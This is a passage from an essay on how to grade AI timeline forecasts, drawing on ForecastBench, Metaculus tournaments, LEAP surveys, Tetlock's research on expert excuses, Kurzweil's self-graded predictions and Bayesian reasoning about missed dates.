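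By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A score for the date would treat two people who both predicted parity in 2026 alike, even if one expected AI to develop good judgement and the other expected a flawed test. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the flawed-test explanation, but the distinction is real. Other evidence favours the explanation that AI developed good judgement. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, including in a Metaculus competition.

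### Early results without a clear bias

The first gradings of AI forecasts found no general tendency to be early or late. In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates for milestones such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. By early 2023, enough of the dates had passed to score the forecasts. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, better than the score of about 0.36 expected from random answers using the same 10%, 50% and 90% chances.

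The graders also tested timing by shifting every forecast and scoring it again. The experts' score would have been 0.26 if they had expected each development later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if they had expected it sooner by the same factor. Both shifts made the score worse, so the forecasts weren't consistently too early or too late by anything close to that factor. But the test can't detect errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

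Metaculus's early record on AI was similar. The site's community averaged 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. On 88 questions about a quantity or date, it had a CRPS of 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.172. Metaculus rescales each question's range to a length of 1, so on a question with a ten-year range, a forecaster would score 0.096 by naming one date with certainty and missing by just under a year.

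Metaculus concluded that its forecasters had done better on questions about quantities and dates than on yes-or-no questions. This is probably right, because the community's score was 44% better than the baseline for quantities and dates, and 17% better than the baseline for yes-or-no questions. Comparing each score with its own baseline is fairer than comparing the raw scores of 0.096 and 0.207. The CRPS, which gives the 0.096, averages over every cut-off in the range, including many so far from the answer that almost anyone would get them right.

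Opposite errors did cancel out in a later Metaculus tournament. Open Philanthropy paid for 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at where each answer fell within the forecast distribution and found no bias overall. By subject, though, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

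Prieto doubted that all of these questions were about AI. One concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations and sometimes lack the chips that AI uses. If he is right, the benchmark results are the better guide, and they already showed that forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress. He found no near misses among the benchmark forecasts, such as a reasonable prediction upset by a result published the day before the deadline.

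### When forecasts became too slow

The questions from the 2022 tournament that have since resolved show the same error more clearly. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
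| Best score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' median date was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030, five years too late. Their log scores were 3.8 and 2.5, which means both groups gave what happened a low probability, though the experts gave it a higher one.

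Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were about equally accurate. This is partly because experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was about 30 times too high, and the experts' was about 60 times too high.

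The AI Digest survey for 2025 attracted people who were much more likely to expect rapid progress. Epoch AI reports that half of the survey's 421 forecasters expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey fixed the date at the end of 2025, and respondents predicted how far AI would have progressed by then.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
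|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
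| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for the one on hacking. Some forecasters got a mechanism wrong when they expected scrutiny to deter companies from publishing high hacking scores.

An error in a level can also be expressed as an error in time. By Epoch AI's estimate, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was really about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, because the survey's figure was out of date. If revenue then grew steadily to $30.4 billion, it passed $16 billion after

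ln(16 ÷ 6.4) ÷ ln(30.4 ÷ 6.4) = 0.59 years

or about seven months. The forecast was too low by almost half, but only about five months late. When something grows this fast, a bad miss on the level can be a small miss on the date. For slow-moving quantities it is the other way round.

LEAP's forecasts had the same problem within months. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard questions of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the predicted date was still about five years too late.

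*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

Todd, a panel member, gives two reasons his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and if doublings come at a steady rate, the next step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September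 2026.

In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted AI capabilities for the year. By early March, its forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too low.

### The Millennium problems

The largest miss in this direction concerns mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median was about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. It took 21 months instead of the expected 29 years or so, which gives the researchers' forecast a pace multiplier of about 17, compared with a low of 0.17 (for uplift) in the *AI 2027* authors' gradings of their own scenario.

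The researchers' forecasts had not been moving in the right direction, either. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 survey put such a solution 27 years away, in about 2050. A year later, after rapid progress in AI mathematics, the date was four years further off. The samples differed, so the change may be noise, but it gives no sign that researchers were correcting their forecasts.

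People with more practice at forecasting did better, though not well. In late 2025, Metaculus users' median date for the next Millennium problem to be solved, by a human or machine, was September 2031, and they gave only a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. Those forecasts appear in a list of related questions on the page for *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). By the end of November 2026, Brune and van Erven (2026) could list both the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes among the year's results in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*.

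LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and scored 0.86, but he wasn't necessarily more pessimistic than the median expert. An expert could expect a solution in 2038 and still score well on the 2040 deadline when it came in 2026. Testing whether forecasters expect events too late therefore requires scoring the nearest deadline as well.

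LEAP forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Those who gave low probabilities mostly didn't mention the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. His later date, mid-2026, was only about two months before the solution, but OpenAI published it, not DeepMind. The optimists were right that leading companies were close to such a result, and scoring forecasters' reasons would have given them some credit for that.

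### Asking for a date only if the event happens

LEAP's 2026 surveys come closer to separating whether an event will happen from when. In May and June the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming that such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. The likely causes forecasters named most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

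These are the same three questions that D and E answered about their AI incident, though with only a ranking for the causes. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives about a 31% chance of a major event by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

The multiplication matters because the conditional date is more likely to be quoted. In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI roughly as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the panellists would agree by 2100, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's summary gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". But the overall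 chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40% (80% of 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058. A grader who used 2050 would hold the experts to a date about seven years too early.

Forecasts are also harder to interpret when the panel's own opinion settles the question. An early LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The institute presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one will. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but it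 still depends on when people agree rather than on when the technology arrives.

A question about regulation shows how narrow criteria can affect timing. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models. That ruling is correct given the question's wording, but people who had expected governments to intervene within months understood the situation better than a result of "not yet" suggests.

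### Does a good short-run record carry over?

Tournament organisers hope that accuracy on questions like these will show whom to believe about the distant future. Some evidence supports this. In the Good Judgment Project, most superforecasters stayed near the top from one year to the next, so their skill was more than luck. Prieto found no sign that Metaculus forecasts got worse as the horizon lengthened from under a year to about two years. Todd says that his forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes.

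In the direct test, however, the correlation between 2022 tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero for every risk. Individual forecasters also didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

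This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The best and worst groups in the 2022 tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect. The 38 questions also mixed AI with hydrogen prices and bioweapons, and there is no particular reason to expect someone who understands hydrogen prices to be right about AI. The questions due in 2030 will be a better test.

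A separate project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. Their estimates were much closer when they considered whether AI would cause severe harm, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years. The concerned group gave 40% and the skeptical group gave 30%. This question covers more kinds of harm, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of their disagreement is about timing.

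If so, the slow forecasts of the past few years should have some bearing on risk estimates. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Anyone whose low estimate of risk this century depends on AI developing slowly has good reason to raise it. But a person can also think the risk is low because she expects people to keep control of very capable systems, and how quickly AI passes mathematics tests is little evidence about that.

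## Should a near miss on the date earn partial credit?

Forecasters who narrowly miss a date often argue for partial credit, a mark between hit and miss for a forecast that was nearly right. Almost anyone whose forecast has failed can find grounds for claiming it, however fair it sounds. Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock spent nearly 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts and recorded what they said when they were wrong.

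### Almost right, but never almost wrong

According to Collins, a typical question in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The expert divided ten points among them. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience. But they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a third of the points, and they did worse than a simple rule that predicted the recent past would continue.

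Accuracy depended more on how the experts thought than on what they knew. Tetlock found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. He took both names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin.

LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, lists seven defences that experts used after a failure:

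- The test of the forecast was logically flawed.
- An unlikely shock from outside upset it.
- It was a close call.
- It was right, but at the wrong time.
- The future is hopelessly unpredictable.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was bad luck.

Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did.

Experts rarely let their rivals claim that a wrong forecast was almost right. In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. It broke up in 1991, a few months after a failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, which summarizes Tetlock's 1999 paper, reports that experts who were wrong often said they were "almost right", because the coup could have saved communism. Experts who were right very rarely admitted being "almost wrong", although the coup had come just as close to proving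 them wrong. Across the study, experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time.

Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds. He used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate how much each result should have changed an expert's views. After a successful forecast, foxes moved 60% of that amount and hedgehogs 80%. After a failed one, foxes moved 59% and hedgehogs only 19%, and some hedgehogs became more confident. Suppose a success should raise an expert's confidence by ten points and a failure should lower it by ten. After one of each, a fox ends up almost where she started, while a hedgehog gains eight points and loses about two, so she is about six points more confident.

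Tetlock calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that nobody learns anything from what happens, whatever it is (Long Now Foundation, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, 2007).

These figures cover failed forecasts of every kind, so they don't show that claims about timing are especially dishonest, and some of those claims are true. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) treats whether the defences are rational as a separate question from how often experts use them. Unlike the "close call" claim that the coup might have succeeded, the "wrong time" claim that an event is still coming can be checked, provided that the forecaster says by when.

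### What the credit did to the scores

In the 2005 book, Tetlock tested whether scoring adjustments would let the hedgehogs catch up. He gave extra credit for being right with extreme probabilities, made allowances for difficult questions, and gave partial credit for failures that the forecasters called near misses. According to LeCompte, the near-miss credit helped hedgehogs because they had more misses to excuse. But only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap.

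Invented numbers show why the credit has to be so large. A hedgehog gives 90% to each of 20 events, and ten of them happen. A fox gives 60% to each of 20 events, and 12 happen. A grader who wants to be kind can score a failed forecast against an outcome somewhere between 0 and 1, as if the event had partly happened. The average Brier scores are then:

| How the grader treats failures | Hedgehog | Fox |
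|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts as 0 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Every failure counts as 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Every failure counts as 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Half count as complete successes, half as 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The hedgehog catches up with the fox only if the grader treats all her failures as nearly half true. If she and the fox can each plausibly claim a near miss for just half of their failures, she stays behind even when the grader accepts those claims in full.

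Some hedgehogs argued instead that the questions closed too early, and that the long-run trend would prove them right. Collins gives the best answer, which is that the hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about the long run. Likewise, someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects it to take over most work can both say "just wait", but at least one of them must be wrong.

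### Half marks for one-year forecasts

Each issue of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, and (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69 = 57% if a partial counts as half.

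Half credit for partials changes the score much more in some years than in others. For predictions made from 2018 to 2024, it raises the score from 53% to 59%. For those made in 2025, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses, it raises the score from 20% to 45%. The forecasters' latest results are therefore 33 points worse than their earlier record without half credit, but 14 points worse with it. The writers grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of partials, but they publish a reason for every verdict.

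A forecast can earn a partial if it gets the event right but the size wrong, or the trend right but the company behind it wrong. It earns nothing if the event happens after the deadline. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They also marked as a miss their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, though this happened later. They still defend the deadline, arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast," even though they say their misses have more to do with timing than direction.

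This strictness has little effect on the overall score, since half credit for those two predictions would raise it only from 57% to 59%. Half credit for any miss that eventually came true, with no time limit, could raise it as far as 74%, and the score would keep rising for years even though the forecasts had not improved.

The rule is less strict than it sounds, though, because a threshold that was approached but not crossed also counts as a partial. If a company had spent $900 million on a training run by the deadline and reached $1 billion a month later, the billion-dollar forecast would presumably have earned half a mark. A forecast that a takeover would close by the deadline would earn nothing if it closed a month late. Both forecasts would have been off by a month, so it is hard to see why only one should get credit.

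Partial credit may also affect which subjects look predictable. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75% with half credit, while those about geopolitics and investment scored 38% each. Deals and government decisions either happen by the deadline or don't, so they offer fewer chances for partial credit. But the two weaker categories had only four predictions each, including one partial, so the gap is weak evidence of a pattern.

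### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has been much more generous about dates. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in the 1990s in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*:

| Kurzweil's verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
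| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

He added the first two rows together and reported that 86% were correct or essentially correct. This gave him credit for the 12 forecasts in the second row, which hadn't come true yet but which he said were likely to "in the next year or couple of years". He defended his forecast of a supercomputer running at 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by saying that IBM was building one, due to start work in 2012. The event was still censored, meaning it hadn't yet happened, when he did the grading in October 2010.

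Kurzweil had two arguments for counting late predictions. The book made its predictions by decade rather than by year, and his critics had said he was out by decades or centuries, not just a few years, or that the things he predicted would never happen. His example is a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to hold a conversation as convincingly as a person. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033, so Kapor wins the bet even though Kurzweil's view of the future was arguably closer to correct.

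Kurzweil has a point about the comparison. If a critic had named 2100 and a computer passed in 2033, Kurzweil would be four years out and the critic 67. Measured from 2002, when he made the bet, the pace multiplier would be 27 ÷ 31 = 0.87, which is very good for a forecast made so far ahead. This is a reason to ask both people for dates and measure both errors, but not to call a missed deadline correct. A critic who had said 2035 would be only two years out, closer than Kurzweil.

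In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements in total. They found 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a different website, was harsher, at 30% and 57%.

Late events explain very little of the gap between the volunteers' 42% and Kurzweil's own 86%. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his figure would still be 78%. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* also told the volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011, which gave every prediction two extra years.

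Most of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To assess this, he described someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a laptop and a printer, some containing more than one computer, and called the total close to a dozen. Armstrong had told his volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing them. This test is demanding, but closer to what people want from a forecast.

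The volunteers could be wrong too. Readers of the results suggested that the volunteers might not have known about the newest products, and that they were bound to judge vague predictions less charitably than the author would. The success rate also depends on how the book is divided into predictions. One volunteer marked a prediction of intelligent roads for long-distance travel as false, and the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional as true. Counting these as two statements gives a success rate of 50%, even though the passage's only bold claim failed. Kurzweil himself got different figures when he counted in different ways. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* lists an assessment of 108 predictions from the same book in which he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, for a combined 94%.

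When someone counts near misses as hits, other people tend to repeat the combined total. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who mentions that the "essentially correct" predictions were off by a year or two but still calls the result "a stunning 86% accuracy rate".

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements and, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), asked volunteers to judge them as of that year. According to a reader's summary in a repost of the paper, about 24% were true or weakly true and 65% were false or weakly false. Some of the drop could be due to timing. If events move at 0.85 times the predicted pace, a ten-year forecast comes true 1.8 years late, which is within a two-year allowance, but a twenty-year forecast comes true 3.5 years late. An allowance meant to treat long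 and short forecasts alike should therefore grow with the forecast's time horizon. However, half of the statements for 2019 were plainly false, and some, such as computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, were nowhere near coming true.

### A storm at the wrong hour

Weather services check their forecasts every day, so they have had to deal with near misses systematically. Suppose one model forecasts a storm over a town at 3 pm, another forecasts no storm, and the storm arrives at 5 pm. A grader who compares forecasts with the weather hour by hour finds two errors in the first forecast, a false alarm at 3 pm and a miss at 5 pm, but only the miss in the second. The first forecast gets the worse score, even though most people in the town would rather have had it.

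Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It particularly affects detailed models, which predict sharp storms at specific times and places. A coarse model that spreads light rain over the whole afternoon can score better by being less specific.

The same problem can arise in AI forecasting if a tournament asks about each year separately. In an invented example, the first serious AI incident happens in 2028. Ana had given 80% to 2027 and 5% to 2028, and Ben had given 5% to each year.

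| Questions | Ana's total Brier score | Ben's total Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "In 2027?" and "In 2028?" | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| "By the end of 2027?" and "By the end of 2028?" | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Scoring each year separately penalizes Ana twice, for expecting the incident in 2027 and for not expecting it in 2028. The scores on the "by the end of" questions add up to the ranked score, which gives her credit for being close, so she beats Ben, who hardly expected an incident at all.

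Weather services usually can't avoid the problem that way, because storms pass and can recur, so they use tolerance windows. A forecast of a storm at 3 pm might count as a hit if one arrives within two hours either way. They choose the width beforehand and apply it to every forecast, including those of rival models. They often grade with several widths, because an airport may need to know the hour of a storm while a farmer only needs to know the day.

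A wide window also makes it easier to be right by luck. If an event is equally likely in each of ten years, a guess near the middle has a 30% chance of falling within one year of the event and a 70% chance of falling within three. A hit rate within a window therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate that guessing would produce.

### Choosing the window before or after the event

Suppose a forecaster is certain that an AI milestone will come between 2027 and 2036, thinks each of those years equally likely, and must name one. The table compares three ways of grading her. Under the first, the grader announces beforehand that she scores a hit if the event comes within a year of her date. Under the second, the grader starts with the same rule but, once the event has happened, gives her a hit however late it came, reasoning that she saw it coming. The third counts how many years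 she was off.

| Year she names | Chance of a hit, window fixed beforehand | Chance of a hit, lateness forgiven afterwards | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 100% | 4.5 years |
| 2028 | 30% | 100% | 3.7 years |
| 2031 | 30% | 70% | 2.5 years |
| 2036 | 20% | 20% | 4.5 years |

If the grader forgives lateness afterwards, a forecast of 2027 or 2028 can't fail, though neither year is a good estimate of when the event will come. Even if all the forecasters are honest and give different dates, the ones who said "very soon" will get the credit. Vague forecasts do at least as well, because a sympathetic grader can decide after seeing the result whether "within a few years" meant two years or seven.

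Also giving credit when an event happens earlier than forecast would remove the advantage of predicting early dates, but then every date would earn credit and nobody would learn anything from the grades.

The fixed window gives her no reason to name an early date, but it doesn't push her towards the middle of her range, since any year from 2028 to 2035 has the same 30% chance of a hit. It also counts an event 12 months late as a hit and one 13 months late as a miss. Scoring by the years of error works better on both points, because a date in the middle of her range gives the best result and each further month of error adds only a little to the penalty. The CRPS does the same for a forecaster who spreads her probability over many dates.

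A score of this kind also treats both sides of an argument alike, which Tetlock's experts did not. Suppose one forecaster says the event will come in 2029 and another says 2035, and they bet on whether it will happen by the end of 2030. If it comes in January 2031, the second forecaster wins the bet, but the first was closer. If it had come a month earlier, the first would have won, though their errors in years would hardly have changed. The score automatically gives the first forecaster credit for nearly winning the bet and penalizes the second for nearly losing it.

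Partial credit causes a less obvious problem when forecasters give probabilities. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance of happening during 2028. The organisers announce that they will use the Brier score and count an event in 2028 as half true. Her best report is then the average credit she expects:

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%

The forecaster is being honest when she answers 55%, because that is the right answer under these rules. But a hospital that reads it as the chance of an attack by the end of 2027 will be misled by 15 points. If the organisers decide on the credit only after the event, she has to guess how generous they will be, and nobody can tell what her number means. Asking two questions, one for the end of 2027 and one for the end of 2028, would give her the same recognition for being close and give readers two numbers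 they can use.

Graders have fewer options with old forecasts that give only a single date, since nobody can go back and ask for the probabilities. They can still do as Armstrong did and fix the allowance before anyone judges any predictions, then apply it to all of them. Publishing the results for several widths, including zero, would be better still, because readers could see how many successes depend on the allowance.

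## How much should a missed date count against the mechanism?

Partial credit is a way of marking forecasters. Readers also have to decide whether to go on believing a forecaster's explanation, and no mark settles that. It depends on how likely the miss was if the mechanism is right, compared with how likely it was if the mechanism is wrong. Bayes' rule combines the two:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the mechanism is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

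Suppose a reader thinks a mechanism is 60% likely to be right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If it is right, the event has a 70% chance of happening by the forecast date. If it is wrong, the event still has a 10% chance of happening by then for some other reason. The date passes without the event. The chance of this was 30% if the mechanism is right and 90% if it is wrong, so the odds fall to a third of what they were, or 0.5 to 1. The reader should now think the mechanism is 33% likely to be right.

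If the mechanism had implied only a 30% chance by that date, a miss would have been nearly as likely either way (70% against 90%), and belief would have fallen only to 54%. Here are the results for several figures, always starting from 60%:

| Chance of the event by the date, if the mechanism is right | Belief after a success | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 8% |
| 70% | 91% | 33% |
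| 30% | 82% | 54% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% |

The more strongly the mechanism implied that the event would happen in time, the more a miss counts against it and the more a success counts for it. In the bottom row, the event was equally likely with or without the mechanism, so neither result is evidence for or against it.

How much a missed date counts against a mechanism also depends on how likely the event was without it. If the event had a 60% chance of happening by the date even without the mechanism, a miss would lower belief in the mechanism only from 60% to 53%. If nearly everyone got the date wrong, the miss is therefore weak evidence against any one person's explanation.

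Published forecasts seldom include these numbers. The reader in the example would give the event an overall chance of 46% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%). If a forecaster publishes only the 46%, readers don't know how much of it depends on her mechanism, so they can't calculate how much a missed date should lower their confidence in the mechanism.

### When the event comes late, or early

Suppose the event happens one period after the deadline. The chance of that was 20% if the mechanism is right and 5% if it is wrong, so the evidence still favours the mechanism by four to one, compared with seven to one if the event had come on time. The reader's belief in the mechanism drops to 33% at the deadline, then rises to 86% when the event happens, only five points lower than if it had come on time. If the second period also passes without the event, belief falls to 15%.

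The recovery is this strong only because the late event is hard to explain without the mechanism. Some events, such as a data breach at a hospital, eventually happen for many reasons. If the chance of a late event were 20% with or without the mechanism, its arrival would only return the reader's confidence in the mechanism to 60%.

An event that comes earlier than forecast can also count against a mechanism, if the mechanism was a reason to expect slow progress. The AI researchers who in late 2024 expected no solution to a problem of Millennium difficulty until the 2050s presumably had reasons. Suppose one of them thought that such proofs would need a new kind of AI, which implied a 2% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, compared with 20% if she was wrong. The solution in September 2026 was therefore ten times as likely if she was wrong, so if she had been 60% sure of her reasoning,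 she should now be 13% sure.

### Slower, or wrong?

After a miss, forecasters usually say that the mechanism is sound but slower than they thought. Bayes' rule supports about half of this. Split the reader's 60% into a fast version of the mechanism, with a 90% chance of producing the event by the date, and a slow version, with a 30% chance:

| Possibility | Before the deadline | After the miss |
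|---|---|---|
| Mechanism right and fast | 40% | 7% |
| Mechanism right but slow | 20% | 26% |
| Mechanism wrong | 40% | 67% |

The slow version has become more likely, but most of the probability that the fast version lost has gone to the possibility that the mechanism is wrong. A forecaster who moves her date back should therefore also become less sure of her explanation. If she stays 60% sure, she has made only the more comfortable correction, as Tetlock's hedgehogs tended to do.

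How far the date should move depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet. Three forecasters with different beliefs about the hazard rate all wait five years for an event that doesn't come. Their medians are in years from the start:

| Belief about the yearly chance | Median at the start | Median after five years of waiting | Chance in the coming year, at the start and after five years |
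|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 6.6 | 11.6 | 10%, then 10% |
| Either 20% or 2%, equally likely | 8.4 | 24.4 | 11%, then 7% |
| 2% in the first year, rising by two points a year | 7.6 | 9.2 | 2%, then 12% |

If the hazard is known and constant, as with a radioactive atom, the forecaster learns nothing from waiting and is right to move her median date one year later for every year that passes. A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard learns a lot from five years without the event, because they are much more likely at a hazard of 2% a year than at 20%. After those five years, she should move her median date 16 years later.

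Someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous as computing power and algorithms improve will naturally assume a rising hazard. She gave five quiet years a 73% chance at the start, so they are only weak evidence against her view, and she thinks the sixth year is six times as risky as the first. Her position is reasonable but very convenient, since almost nothing can count against it for several years. She should say at the start how fast she expects the hazard to rise.

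All three forecasters are certain that the event will happen eventually. If the first had given it a 20% chance of never happening, ten years without the event would lower her belief that it ever will from 80% to 58%. If a forecaster already knows the hazard rate and is sure that the mechanism works, waiting should therefore only push the forecast date back. If she doubts either, and AI forecasters have good reason to doubt both, waiting should also lower her probability for any given period ahead, unless the hazard has been rising fast enough to make up for it.

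Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how thoroughly a forecast has been tested. If a danger appears only in systems above some level of ability, a year without such systems barely tests the forecast. A few recent years of capable AI agents test an undated warning like Wiener's far better than the six decades before them.

### Dates that keep receding

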